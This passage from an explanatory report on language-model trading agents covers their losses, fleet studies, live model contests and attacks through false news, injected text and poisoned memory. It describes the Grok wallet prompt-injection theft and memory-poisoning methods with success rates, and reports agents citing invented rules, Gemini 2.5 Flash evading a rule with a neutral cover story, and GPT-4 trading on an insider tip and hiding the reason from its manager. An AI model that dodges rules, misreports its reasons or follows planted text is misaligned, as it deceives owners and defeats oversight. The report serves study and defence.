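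Controls can also fail without anyone noticing. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that in May 2021 the same firm sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one share. Months earlier, programmers had tried to remove a check that another system already performed, and a software bug also switched off the check for duplicate orders. That check would have alerted the firm, so its own monitoring raised no alarm. The exchange noticed first, and staff stopped the orders 18 minutes later, after the system had generated 1,066,493. Generating that many at 600 a second takes about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for some time before anyone saw it. The regulator gives no figure for a loss.

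In May 2018, Citigroup lost $2.7 million because only one half of a paired trade in ordinary shares went through, an example of the missing-leg problem. A client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it up and bought 2 million shares with no price limit, but did not see the rejected sale until after the closing auction.

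The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million, although the larger fine covered failings over four years.

### Lobstar Wilde, February 2026

The most widely reported loss by a language-model agent involved a gift to a stranger. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde using OpenClaw, a framework for running personal AI agents. He gave it a crypto wallet with $50,000, an account on X (formerly Twitter) and access to trading services on the Solana blockchain. It could trade tokens and send them to anyone. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent's task was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million.

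Soon after the launch, strangers created a token named after the agent and sent its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online. When one user asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in Solana's own currency) to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent sent him every token it had.

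News reports explain the error differently. MEXC, a crypto exchange, attributes it to a "parsing error" with decimal places, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes it to a misread request. The developer, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, says in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that the trouble began when the agent's session crashed. A tool call contained a name that exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, and from then on the provider rejected every request.

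Pash started a new session, which wiped the agent's working memory. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but that step did not run because the session had crashed. Pash told the agent to read its old conversations. It relearned its habit of tipping strangers, but not the fact that its wallet already held 52 million tokens. It then bought about $300 of the token for the tip, checked its balance only afterwards, and treated the entire balance of 52 million as the new purchase.

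This explanation fits the size of the transfer better than a misplaced decimal point, which would have produced ten or a hundred times the intended amount instead of exactly the full balance. But it is one person's account of his own software, and SolanaFloor reports that some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The blockchain's public records can show that the tokens moved, but not why.

The failure happened in a single transaction, so nobody had time to step in. The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. Pash puts the gift at roughly $450,000, SolanaFloor at $441,000 and ForkLog, another crypto news site, at about $250,000. The token's price was changing quickly, which may explain the gap. All three figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and reportedly received only around $40,000, about 9% of SolanaFloor's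 figure. There were too few buyers for 5% of a new token's supply, and each sale pushed the price down further.

The lower figure better reflects the cash the agent gave away, although a slower sale might have raised more. The agent gave away none of the $50,000 that Pash had put in, apart from about $300 spent on the tip. According to Pash, the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, because the publicity increased trading in the token and the agent received a share of the fees. An owner can hardly rely on such publicity to make up a loss. The tokens had also arrived after the original deposit, so an owner has to count the current balance.

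The missing control was a limit on transfers. Pash's review concentrates on memory and on checking a balance before and after a purchase. Better memory would have prevented this mistake, but a cap enforced by code outside the model, such as $500 per transfer, would have prevented it even if the agent had forgotten what it owned. Pash had chosen not to use such restrictions. SolanaFloor reports that he advised developers to shape an agent's personality and motivations instead of telling it what not to do. The transfer came soon after a restart, when the agent had lost track of what it owned, so a trading agent probably needs tighter limits right after a restart.

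### Other losses by language-model agents

On May 4, 2026, an attacker took crypto from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The wallet came from Bankr, whose bot carries out crypto transactions, and instructions from Grok's X account could move the money. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, then used a coded message to get Grok to authorize a payment. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) identifies the code as Morse and puts the loss at 3 billion tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000.

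The theft used prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads to change what it does, and involved no trading decision. Bankr's founder said that about 80% of the money had come back, which would leave roughly $30,000 in dispute. He also said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The wallet lacked controls to prevent a stranger's gift from widening its permissions and a public post from being enough to approve a large transfer.

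A smaller loss is probably more typical. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, describes giving his agent about $30 to bet on Kalshi, an exchange for event contracts. It did badly on sports but won about 60% of its bets on the price of Bitcoin, and it still lost everything. Winning most bets is no protection if the losing ones cost more. Suppose a contract costs 70 cents and pays $1. With a 60% chance of winning, the average result per contract is

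0.6 × $0.30 − 0.4 × $0.70 = −$0.10.

As far as anyone knows, nothing malfunctioned here, and the small stake was the control that worked. Nesler's better-known test used simulated money, and its agent gained about 7% in 30 days after being down as much as 22%.

These three cases have a named owner or company behind them, or a public transaction record, but many other stories have neither. In March 2026, a viral post claimed that an agent running on Claude had turned $1,000 into $14,216 in 48 hours on Polymarket, a prediction market, while an OpenClaw agent with the same stake lost everything. BingX's *Claude turns $1,000 into $14,216 on Polymarket in 48 hours* repeats the story and notes that the post did not disclose detailed strategies or risk settings. The reported loss is plausible, but there is no more evidence for it than for the gain. Another post, viewed 4.7 million times, claimed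 a return of 5,860% in two days. The Los Angeles Times reports that a different account, also run by an AI agent, debunked it as impossible.

MEXC also reports that several leading models, including GPT-5, lost more than half of their trading capital within weeks. This claim is brief and secondhand, so the losses would need to be checked against the original records before being treated as confirmed. Crypto exchanges earn fees when agents trade, so they have an interest in these stories whether the agents make or lose money.

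### Failures that nobody reports

We can't tell from these cases how often trading agents fail, because no one publishes a count of all failures or of all the agents running. If one in every 1,000 of Robinhood's roughly 200,000 agent customers lost an entire average balance of $1,250 to a malfunction, there would be 200 failures and $250,000 in losses. Those failures might not produce a single news story, whereas one comical transfer with a quoted value of $441,000 received worldwide coverage.

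Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they collect what journalists have already found. The AI Incident Database entry on the Grok wallet is based on two news reports. Crypto losses are probably overrepresented, since anyone can see a large transfer on a public blockchain, while a loss in a brokerage account is private unless the customer complains or a regulator steps in.

Prevented failures are even harder to count. If Citigroup's London desk had used the New York limit, the system would have cancelled the $444 billion basket immediately, and the public would probably never have heard of it. Even the regulator had trouble getting this information. In 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority asked banks to use their records of accidents and near misses to decide which trading controls to automate first, but Citigroup's reply did not address this.

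Inspections can find weaknesses that have not yet caused a loss. The same regulator found that Citigroup traders had changed the maximum order size in one pricing system about 985 times over about 14 months without the required approval, and that 31 of those changes raised the limit. The notice does not link these changes to any accident, so a list of losses would have missed them.

Case reports may also overstate how much a missing control mattered. The SEC found, surely correctly, that a simple second check of the installation could have averted Knight's disaster. But its findings do not show how many brokers skipped the same check for years without harm, or how many performed it and still missed an error. Estimating how much a control reduces losses would require comparing many similar systems with and without it, including those where nothing went wrong.

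## How do language-model trading agents behave in long deployments?

Individual accidents show little about how trading agents behave on ordinary days. The two largest records of that behavior come from DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents. One covers the fleet of 3,505 real-money agents mentioned earlier, and the other covers several hundred agents that traded mostly simulated money over a summer.

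The same seven researchers wrote both papers, which describe systems that their own laboratory built and ran. Their main conclusion is that the software around the model matters more than the model, and they make that software. They also published poor trading results and withdrew three of their earlier findings, which makes the unflattering numbers easier to believe. Anyone can check the first system's trades on a public blockchain, but the laboratory keeps the second system's raw records private.

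### Three weeks with real money

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the first system, DX Terminal Pro. From February 26 to March 18, 2026, users deposited ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in separate vaults, and agents traded it for 12 memecoins, which are joke tokens with no business behind them. Users guided their agents by writing strategies in plain language and setting five sliders, which controlled settings such as trading activity and trade size. They could also pause an agent or withdraw uninvested ether, but they could not pick trades. Only users could withdraw funds, and agents had to trade within fixed limits. Every agent ran the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which chose about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The prompt template stayed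 the same for all 21 days.

Most owners lost money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that 16.2% of vaults finished in profit and that the median return was 0.492×, which presumably means the typical vault ended with about 49% of what its owner had put in. Yet owners withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ETH they had deposited, or 92%. The paper does not explain the difference, but both figures can be right if the larger vaults lost little. For example, nine vaults of 1 ETH that each lose half and one vault of 50 ETH that loses nothing would together keep 92%. Some owners may also have withdrawn ether that their agents had never invested.

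Fees were probably a large part of the problem. Each trade cost 2.3%, more than four times the half a cent per dollar assumed in the earlier loss model. On about $20 million of trading, that comes to roughly $460,000. If an agent used its whole balance for every trade and prices never moved, it would lose half its money in 30 trades:

0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50.

The agents recorded about 86 actions per vault on the blockchain, but most of them traded only part of their balance each time.

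The team also reports that 99.9% of transactions settled successfully. That figure covers only transactions that had passed the system's checks, and it doesn't measure whether the trades were good.

### Invented rules and one moved sentence

Before the launch, the team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. It ran test populations of around 2,000 agents and replayed 3,000 recorded situations with different prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning by stated motive. The failures below come from these tests unless stated otherwise.

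In one version, 57% of sell decisions cited a rule that did not exist, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". The prompt used law-like wording and included a log of the agent's recent decisions, which the agents treated as precedents. After the team removed the law-like wording, labeled the log as context and told the agents not to invent thresholds or named rules, the share fell to 3%.

The problem was more common in the live event. The team found fabrication in 13.3% of trades early on and 6.1% three weeks later, and in 41% to 54% of decisions to do nothing. These figures are not directly comparable with the 3%, which covered only sales. The prompt did not change during the event, so it cannot explain the improvement. An owner who reads an agent's explanation therefore has to check that the rule it cites exists.

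The team calls a second failure fee paralysis. The agents read about the 2.3% fee before they read anything about the market, and then declined to trade. Fees were the leading reason in 32.5% of decisions to do nothing. The team traced this to the position of one sentence, "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees". Moving it from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of reasoning samples that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%.

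Barton and colleagues report that the model, the market and the wording of the fee sentence all stayed the same. But the prompt version that moved the sentence also introduced minimum rates for doing nothing, so the comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the sentence's position. Those minimums have no obvious connection with fees, so the position probably explains most of the jump in fee-led decisions. The team later put the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%, and fee-led decisions fell below 10%.

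It is unclear whether that was an improvement. The team wanted agents to follow their owners' settings, and an agent that never trades isn't following the settings of an owner who asked for active trading. But an agent that did nothing would have kept its whole deposit, while the typical live vault lost about half, so some of the reluctance to pay 2.3% may have been good judgment.

The minimum rates also caused problems because the agents treated them as targets. Agents on the highest activity setting traded in 8.3% of runs, less than the 10.7% on the middle setting. Similarly, some agents took "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal thirds and kept trading to restore that split. The team replaced the numbers with comparisons. An agent whose prompt says "risk up to $500" may likewise aim to risk $500.

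In the most dramatic test failure, the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours after the price of a token called DOGPANTS crashed. They took the crash as proof of a failed investment, but it resulted from the event's rules. The event periodically eliminated the token with the lowest total market value, used the money in its trading pool to buy the leading token, and compensated holders of the eliminated one. Owners who held an eliminated token through the crash could end up better off than those who sold.

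The price data was correct and each sale was a valid order, so a check on individual orders would have found nothing wrong. The prompt had described the crash before the payout. After the researchers changed it to describe the payout first, the affected agents invested 78.0% of their capital, up from 42.9%. The researchers do not report whether the change made the agents any money.

These prompt tests are the strongest causal evidence from DX Terminal Pro, because the team could replay the same situations with different wording. The differences between owners in the live event are only correlations. Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as owners who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Of the 87 owners who used the sliders and the strategy form but never the chat, 41% made a profit. Owners chose their own approach, so the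 more successful ones may simply have been more experienced. To find out whether specific instructions help, the team would have to assign them at random.

### The hour when 1,544 agents bought FEET

Of the 3,454 active vaults, 1,544 bought a token called FEET within one hour on March 1. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute, compared with an average of about 10 actions a minute across all tokens over the whole event.

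The agents did not communicate, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase increased the trading volume and momentum shown in the next agent's prompt. Of the 908 agents that bought on launch day, only 82 still held the token when the team checked. Of those, 89% had a loss, and the average result was −20.1%. The agents that sold earlier may have done better or worse.

This is real-money evidence for the herding that Wang and Saxena produced in their simulated market, but Barton and colleagues did not isolate a cause. A shared model, shared prompt and shared data could each have contributed, and human memecoin traders also chase whatever is rising. Researchers could separate these causes by running several models side by side, or by hiding the volume figures from some agents.

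Some of the other figures are weaker evidence of herding than they seem. The team recorded a "sell cascade" whenever 10 or more vaults sold one token inside a 10-minute window, and it found 3,878 of them. But at the event's average rate, each of 12 tokens would have about eight trades in 10 minutes, so a fairly ordinary busy spell could qualify. The largest cascade is better evidence, with 438 sales of one token and a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents. The average overlap between portfolios also rose from 0.304 to 0.473, where 1 means identical holdings, but the event kept eliminating tokens, so the agents had fewer to choose from.

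Agents with the same model sometimes traded in opposite directions because their settings, holdings and instructions differed. Of all trades, 92.9% took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. But this measure counts a period with 400 purchases and one sale as two-sided, so it does not rule out most agents rushing to buy or sell at once.

### Leverage that ignored volatility

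The laboratory's later fleet traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow an asset's price, never expire and make leverage easy. Users created 500 to 599 agents on the team's platform, and 91 to 117 were active at a time. The team analyzed their activity from June 8 to August 15, 2026. Prices came from the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Most accounts held a simulated $10,000, but six users also traded real money in positions of $14 to $2,000. The researchers pooled the two kinds of trades, so the results below are mostly simulated and do not measure real losses.

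The team split 6,400 closed positions into six nearly equal groups, according to how much the asset's price had been moving in the previous 24 hours.

| Volatility before the trade | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Median notional | Share liquidated | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
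| Third | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Highest | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was 5 in every group, although prices in the last group moved 5.7 times as much as in the first. At that leverage, a price move of about 20% in the wrong direction uses up the money behind the position. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is √24 times the hourly one. The distance to liquidation, measured in typical daily moves, is then

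20 / (0.31 × √24) ≈ 13 in the calmest group, and

20 / (1.75 × √24) ≈ 2.3 in the most volatile group.

To keep the same distance in the most volatile group, an agent would have to cut its leverage to about 0.9, which means not borrowing. The agents instead took somewhat larger positions in volatile assets.

The liquidation rate climbed to 4.6% in the third volatility group and then leveled off. The median result got worse in every successive group, and it still worsened with volatility when the researchers excluded liquidated positions. The data therefore clearly show that the agents ignored volatility, but not how many liquidations resulted from it. In real trading, liquidation would also have come sooner, because the simulator closed positions roughly twice as late as Hyperliquid would have.

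The agents' leverage depended mainly on their owners' settings. Each step up on the risk slider was associated with an extra 0.425 of leverage, and agents mostly followed any leverage figure in their owners' instructions. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. An agent that started at 5 times leverage generally kept using it, whatever the market was doing.

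Of the 6,400 positions, 205 ended in liquidation, and these made up 74% of the gross loss. Agents that followed a momentum strategy (buying what has been rising or selling what has been falling) with trading frequency set to the maximum held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the liquidations. Roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of other positions. Seventy agents used this configuration, so the 128 liquidations cannot all come from one broken agent. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

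This is a correlation. Owners who choose the maximum frequency may also ask for higher leverage or prefer more volatile assets, and the researchers did not test whether lowering the slider from 5 to 4 prevents liquidations. But a platform doesn't need to know the cause to set a lower leverage limit for the configuration where most of the liquidations happen.

### Why stating the danger did not restrain the agents

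To make the agents more careful, the team instructed them in the prompt to calculate and write down how far the price could move before liquidation, each time before opening a position. Agents gave this figure in 45% of the runs in which they opened a position. Doing so did not change the size of their positions, and 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others.

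The researchers think that agents tended to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade, and writing down the number almost certainly didn't cause the extra liquidations. Since the sizes were the same, the gap between 5.8% and 1.2% must come from something else, perhaps the choice of asset or the holding time. Trades weren't randomly assigned to include the statement, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the requirement. A fair test would compare all trades under a prompt with the requirement to all trades under one without it.

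The requirement could fail even when the agent follows it. Suppose an owner's settings lead the agent to use 5 times leverage, and it correctly writes that liquidation is 20% away. Unless it is also told that 20% is too close for this asset, or that it must borrow less, it places the same order as before. Code that reduces leverage when volatility rises would change the order regardless of what the agent wrote. The researchers recommend this kind of fix but had not yet tested it on live trades.

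In the second fleet, listing a contract in the prompt made agents more likely to choose it. This is the fleet's only finding that the researchers call a "clean causal result". The prompt listed nine of the roughly 100 available contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. The agents opened 46.5% of their positions in listed contracts, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. Because agents might have sought out fast-moving assets anyway, the team compared the third-biggest gainer, which was listed, with the fourth, which was not but had nearly the same recent price move. Agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times, and the team estimated that listing increased selection by a factor of 1.75.

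Software around the model also left some positions unprotected. Agents could attach orders that automatically close a position at a set loss or gain, but in one 48-hour period a quota error caused 24 of 35 new positions to open without them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* estimates that automatic exits at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing very large losses. The fleet would still not have made a profit.

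Deleted instructions could also remain in an agent's memory. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had already deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. An owner who changes an instruction would reasonably assume the old one no longer applies.

Over four days in August, the fleet's agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The comparison is rough because the team drew the human sample from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favor successful traders, and most of the agents traded in a simulator that left out some real costs.

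Replacing the model might not have helped much. The team replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. The models differed in consistency. When asked three times to choose a trade in the same situation, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models changed theirs in roughly 90% to 95%. These changes did not measurably affect the results, because all the choices were about as good as random ones.

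### Live contests between models

Contests run by other companies provide a partial check on these findings. The best known is Alpha Arena, from the startup Nof1. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. All six received the same instructions and price data, but no news. The first season began on October 18, 2025, and lasted 17 days.

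Four of the six models lost money. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports the organizers' results, in which Qwen3-Max gained 22.3%, DeepSeek also made a profit, and GPT-5 lost more than 62%. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, Grok 4 lost 45.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7%. ForkLog reports a final balance of $5,799 for Claude, which would be a loss of 42%. The six accounts together lost 28% if Sina's figure for Claude is right, or 30% if ForkLog's is.

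An agent's early results can be misleading. On October 19, with about $10,300 in its account, Claude opened a Bitcoin position worth about $67,000 at 20 times leverage. A fall of less than 4% would have triggered liquidation. The price rose. Claude held the position through 443 consecutive checks, and by early the next morning its account was up 23%. Two weeks later, it had lost that gain and at least 30% of its original money.

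A second round followed in November and December, with eight models in four contests on US technology stocks. Sina reports that they traded synthetic contracts tracking those stocks. Each model again received $10,000 per contest, for a total of $320,000 across all models. A Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) says that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money, roughly $107,000. According to ForkLog, the strongest model, Grok 4.20, made a profit in all four contests, which would leave two profitable results among the other 28.

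Qwen won the first season with only 43 trades, by Sina's count. In one contest of the second round, it made 1,418 trades, while Grok made 158 under the same prompt. A low trade count in one market is apparently a poor guide to how often a model will trade in another.

Each contest was short and ran only once, and highly leveraged trading will produce a few big winners by luck. Jim Moran, a blogger, compared 11 such arenas and found that at least one model made money in every arena, but the median model made money in only two. Nof1 also has a commercial interest, since it is developing a system for ordinary investors to build trading agents. But its founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves".

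*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is more favorable, reporting that agents can trade profitably in real time and often beat buying and holding. One agent gained 39.66% on ether in one setup but lost money on Bitcoin. Another gained 3.79% on a stock with one model but lost 6.89% on the same stock with a different model. With so many combinations of agents, models and assets, some will do well by chance. The DX researchers describe the study's trading arena as a simulated market, and simulated trades often leave out costs that real ones incur.

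Nof1's experience supports two of the DX findings about prompts. Several models misread a price series listed from newest to oldest, even though the prompt explained the order, and they stopped when Nof1 reversed the list. Fees also consumed most of the early returns because the agents traded too often. Nof1 responded by asking for fewer, larger positions and introducing leverage. In the loss model, this reduces trading costs but increases open exposure.

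Nof1 also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash evaded a temporary rule during development that barred it from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's internal reasoning contained complaints about the limit. The model then restarted the count by issuing a new trading plan, for which it gave a neutral explanation, and went back to holding.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported a more serious deception in 2023. It gave GPT-4 a simulated job as a stock trader and an illegal insider tip, and put it under pressure to perform. The model often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason. The experiment used an older model and no real money, so it cannot show how often today's trading agents would do the same. Nof1's test was not a replication, but in both cases the model's explanation to others left out the real reason for its action, so a supervisor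 who read only those explanations would have missed both deceptions.

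## What happens when the information an agent reads is false or slanted?

An agent can follow its owner's instructions exactly and still place a harmful order if it reads false or slanted information. This information can come from public text that strangers can write, such as news and social media posts. It can also come from the agent's tools or memory, which supply prices, balances and notes on past trades, or from another agent's message in designs where one agent analyzes and another trades. A thief may plant the error, or a careless publisher or software bug may cause it. Nearly all the measurements below come from simulations.

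### False headlines

In their study of academic designs, Wang and Saxena gave three 2026 models a simulated position of 300 shares. In half the cases, the model also saw one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares. Luna never traded without the report, so its sales must have been a response to it.

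The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The worst for a single company was a fake press release in 2000 about Emulex, a network equipment maker that lost $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | DeepSeek | Gemini | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | 99% | 96% | Under 4% |
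| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | 99% | 90% | Under 4% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 25% | 97% | 0% |

Luna usually held on the Associated Press and Pentagon items because they needed confirmation, but it sold on the press release every time. Gemini's 96% comes from a version of the 2013 tweet that replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". When the tweet named him, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. It apparently recognized the event, which would not help with a new hoax.

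Someone can profit from a false headline without tampering with any agent, by selling the stock short before posting it. When 400 simulated agents reacted to the SEC report, their owners lost 5.2% of their holdings.

Public text can also carry prompt injection, as in the theft from the Grok wallet. Wang and Saxena collected success rates from tests on general-purpose agents. In one test, hidden commands worked in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another, attacks that adapted to defenses worked in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4. A filter for hidden commands may catch some of these attacks, but it will miss a false headline because the headline contains no command.

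### A month of false data

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of agent in a replay of the October 2025 market. The adaptive agent chose its own tools as it went, while the procedural agent always followed the same stages of analysis, decision and order. Each started with a simulated $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index. Each test falsified one thing, and the table shows the return over the month.

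| What the researchers falsified | Adaptive agent: true data | Adaptive agent: false data | Procedural agent: true data | Procedural agent: false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and social media | 11.59% | 5.26% | Not reported | 5.83% |
| Stored records of past trades | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

News stories about invented crises and breakthroughs cut the adaptive agent's return by more than half from the 11.59% it made with real news, or about $320 less on its $5,000. But the agent made 7.81% with no news, so the false stories lowered its return by only about 2.5 percentage points compared with reading nothing. Real news also more than doubled the account's volatility, and some of the 11.59% may have been luck.

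Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.83% return under false news as close to its normal result. In their other tests, its normal return was 0.91% or 0.99%, so the comparison does not establish that a fixed sequence of steps protects an agent from false news. The study also left out fees and slippage. It gives only one result per condition, so the smaller differences could be chance, though a loss of 61.02% is much harder to explain that way.

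### Why a false view of its own positions is so damaging

The procedural agent lost so much because it could not see the effect of its own trades. The researchers made it read the same positive holding at every check, whatever it really owned. It sold some shares to rebalance, saw the same holding again, and sold more. The simulator allowed short sales, so the agent kept selling after it had no shares left.

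Suppose an agent owns 10 shares at $100 and sells five at each check because it always sees 10. After n checks, it really holds

10 − 5n shares.

The agent owns no shares after two checks. With correct data, it would have stopped selling then, but it keeps selling, and after 12 checks it is short 50 shares, a position of $5,000. If the price then rises 20%, it loses $1,000.

A false headline may cause only one bad trade, because the agent can see its new position afterward. If the agent reads a false figure for its holdings, it can't see that its position has changed, so it repeats the trade, much as Knight Capital's router kept trading after its customers' orders were complete.

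The procedural agent's use of capital, meaning its average exposure as a share of the account's value, rose from 20.78% to 646.86%. The account was shrinking, so this does not mean the agent was short six times its original $5,000. At its lowest point, the account had lost 91.97% of its peak value. If the peak was about $5,000, about $400 remained, and a short position of $2,600 would have been 650% of that.

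In the opposite error, the adaptive agent always saw zero shares of one stock and kept buying. Prices happened to rise, so its return went up from 7.81% to 9.83%, but its largest position also grew from 39% of the account to 63%. An owner who watched only the profits would have missed the fault. A cash account would limit this kind of buying. A ban on short sales would have stopped the procedural agent at zero shares and prevented nearly all of its loss, even with the false reading.

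### Altered memory in crypto agents

False information planted in an agent's memory can affect an order much later. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues demonstrated this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for crypto agents, in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025). The Princeton-led team first got an agent to send them 0.001 ether of real money by posting a request on X. Instructing the agent to treat outside text as data, not commands, stopped that attack.

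The instruction failed after the team altered the agent's memory. ElizaOS used one shared memory for all users and platforms, so text entered on Discord, a chat service, later redirected a payment that someone requested on X. The payment used test currency with no value.

The team then built a simulated benchmark of more than 150 crypto tasks. Against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model tested, commands planted in outside data almost never worked, but altered memories succeeded in 55.1% of cases. The benchmark assumed that the attacker had already changed the memory, so the figure doesn't account for how hard that would be.

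Extra training helped far more than warnings in the prompt. Training a smaller model on examples of altered memories cut the attacks' success rate from 85.1% to 1.7% (from 103 of 121 attempts to two). The tests used single-step tasks, and longer tasks may be harder to protect.

Tests on newer models suggest that the weakness persists, although none involved trading. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), carefully written prompts kept most false entries out until the attack was adapted to them. The share of attacks that got through then rose from 6.2% to 64.6% with Kimi K2.6 and from 0.4% to 21.8% with DeepSeek V4. In the same study, detectors that examined a model's internal activity did better and could usually tell poisoned documents from clean ones.

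In *MemPoison* (2026), altered memories changed answers across model families, and no single type of defense stopped them all. The memory entries that were hardest to catch looked harmless alone and misled the agent only in combination or in a particular situation. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing defenses against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks.

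The highest published attack success rates may overstate the practical danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one earlier attack, which reportedly got false entries into memory over 95% of the time, was tested mostly under idealized conditions.

### Messages from other agents

When one agent summarizes the news for a trading agent, it can pass on a rumor as its own conclusion, with no sign of where the rumor came from. Wang and Saxena found that the published code of StockAgent, a simulated market, puts every agent's forum posts unfiltered into all the other agents' prompts the next day, so one faulty agent can mislead the whole group.

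Adding more agents provides less protection than one might expect, because they often share a model and read the same stories. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. They also tested a prompt modeled on designs with several roles, in which analysts summarized the market and a risk manager urged caution. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each negative headline, and Luna in at least 20. However, urging an agent to protect its capital, as the risk manager does, may make it more likely to sell.

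*TrustTrade* (2026) proposes a more selective kind of agreement that gives credible reports more weight and adds market signals calculated by ordinary code. This made the agents' decisions more consistent in tests on data from early 2024, but the system still relies on reports written by language models, which can leave out facts or slant them.

### True statements that mislead

Filters look for something wrong with a text, such as a hidden command, an invented figure or a fake source. In their options study, Wang and Saxena point out that an accurate but selective text has none of these. Suppose a company has had ten pieces of good news and ten of bad. Each good item multiplies the odds of a price rise by 1.2, and each bad item divides them by 1.2. An agent that reads all 20 puts the chance of a rise at 50%. If it sees only eight of the good items and one of the bad, the odds become

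1.2⁸⁻¹ ≈ 3.6 to 1, or a 78% chance.

All nine items the agent read were true. The agent would have to know how somebody had chosen them to correct the estimate, and it could not learn that from the items themselves.

The way information is presented can also change an agent's decisions. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment on pricing agents in which changing the number format, reordering competitors or adding commentary changed the decisions of 12 models, although the underlying figures stayed the same. The DX team saw a similar effect, with no attacker involved, when it moved one true sentence about fees.

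A human approver may not catch the resulting order. The agent might read in an article that the protective option in a spread usually expires worthless, which is true, and leave that option out. The approver would then see a routine order that collects a payment, although the worst loss could be about 25 times as large, as in the earlier example. The approval screen shows neither the article nor the missing option. Wang and Saxena derived this from how options pay off and did not test it on a live agent.

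### Checking the data before the order

Trusted feeds are the most obvious defense. A publisher can sign its data so that software can verify its source, which blocks data from unknown sources but does not make the content true. The four hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so all of them would probably have passed a check of the source's name.

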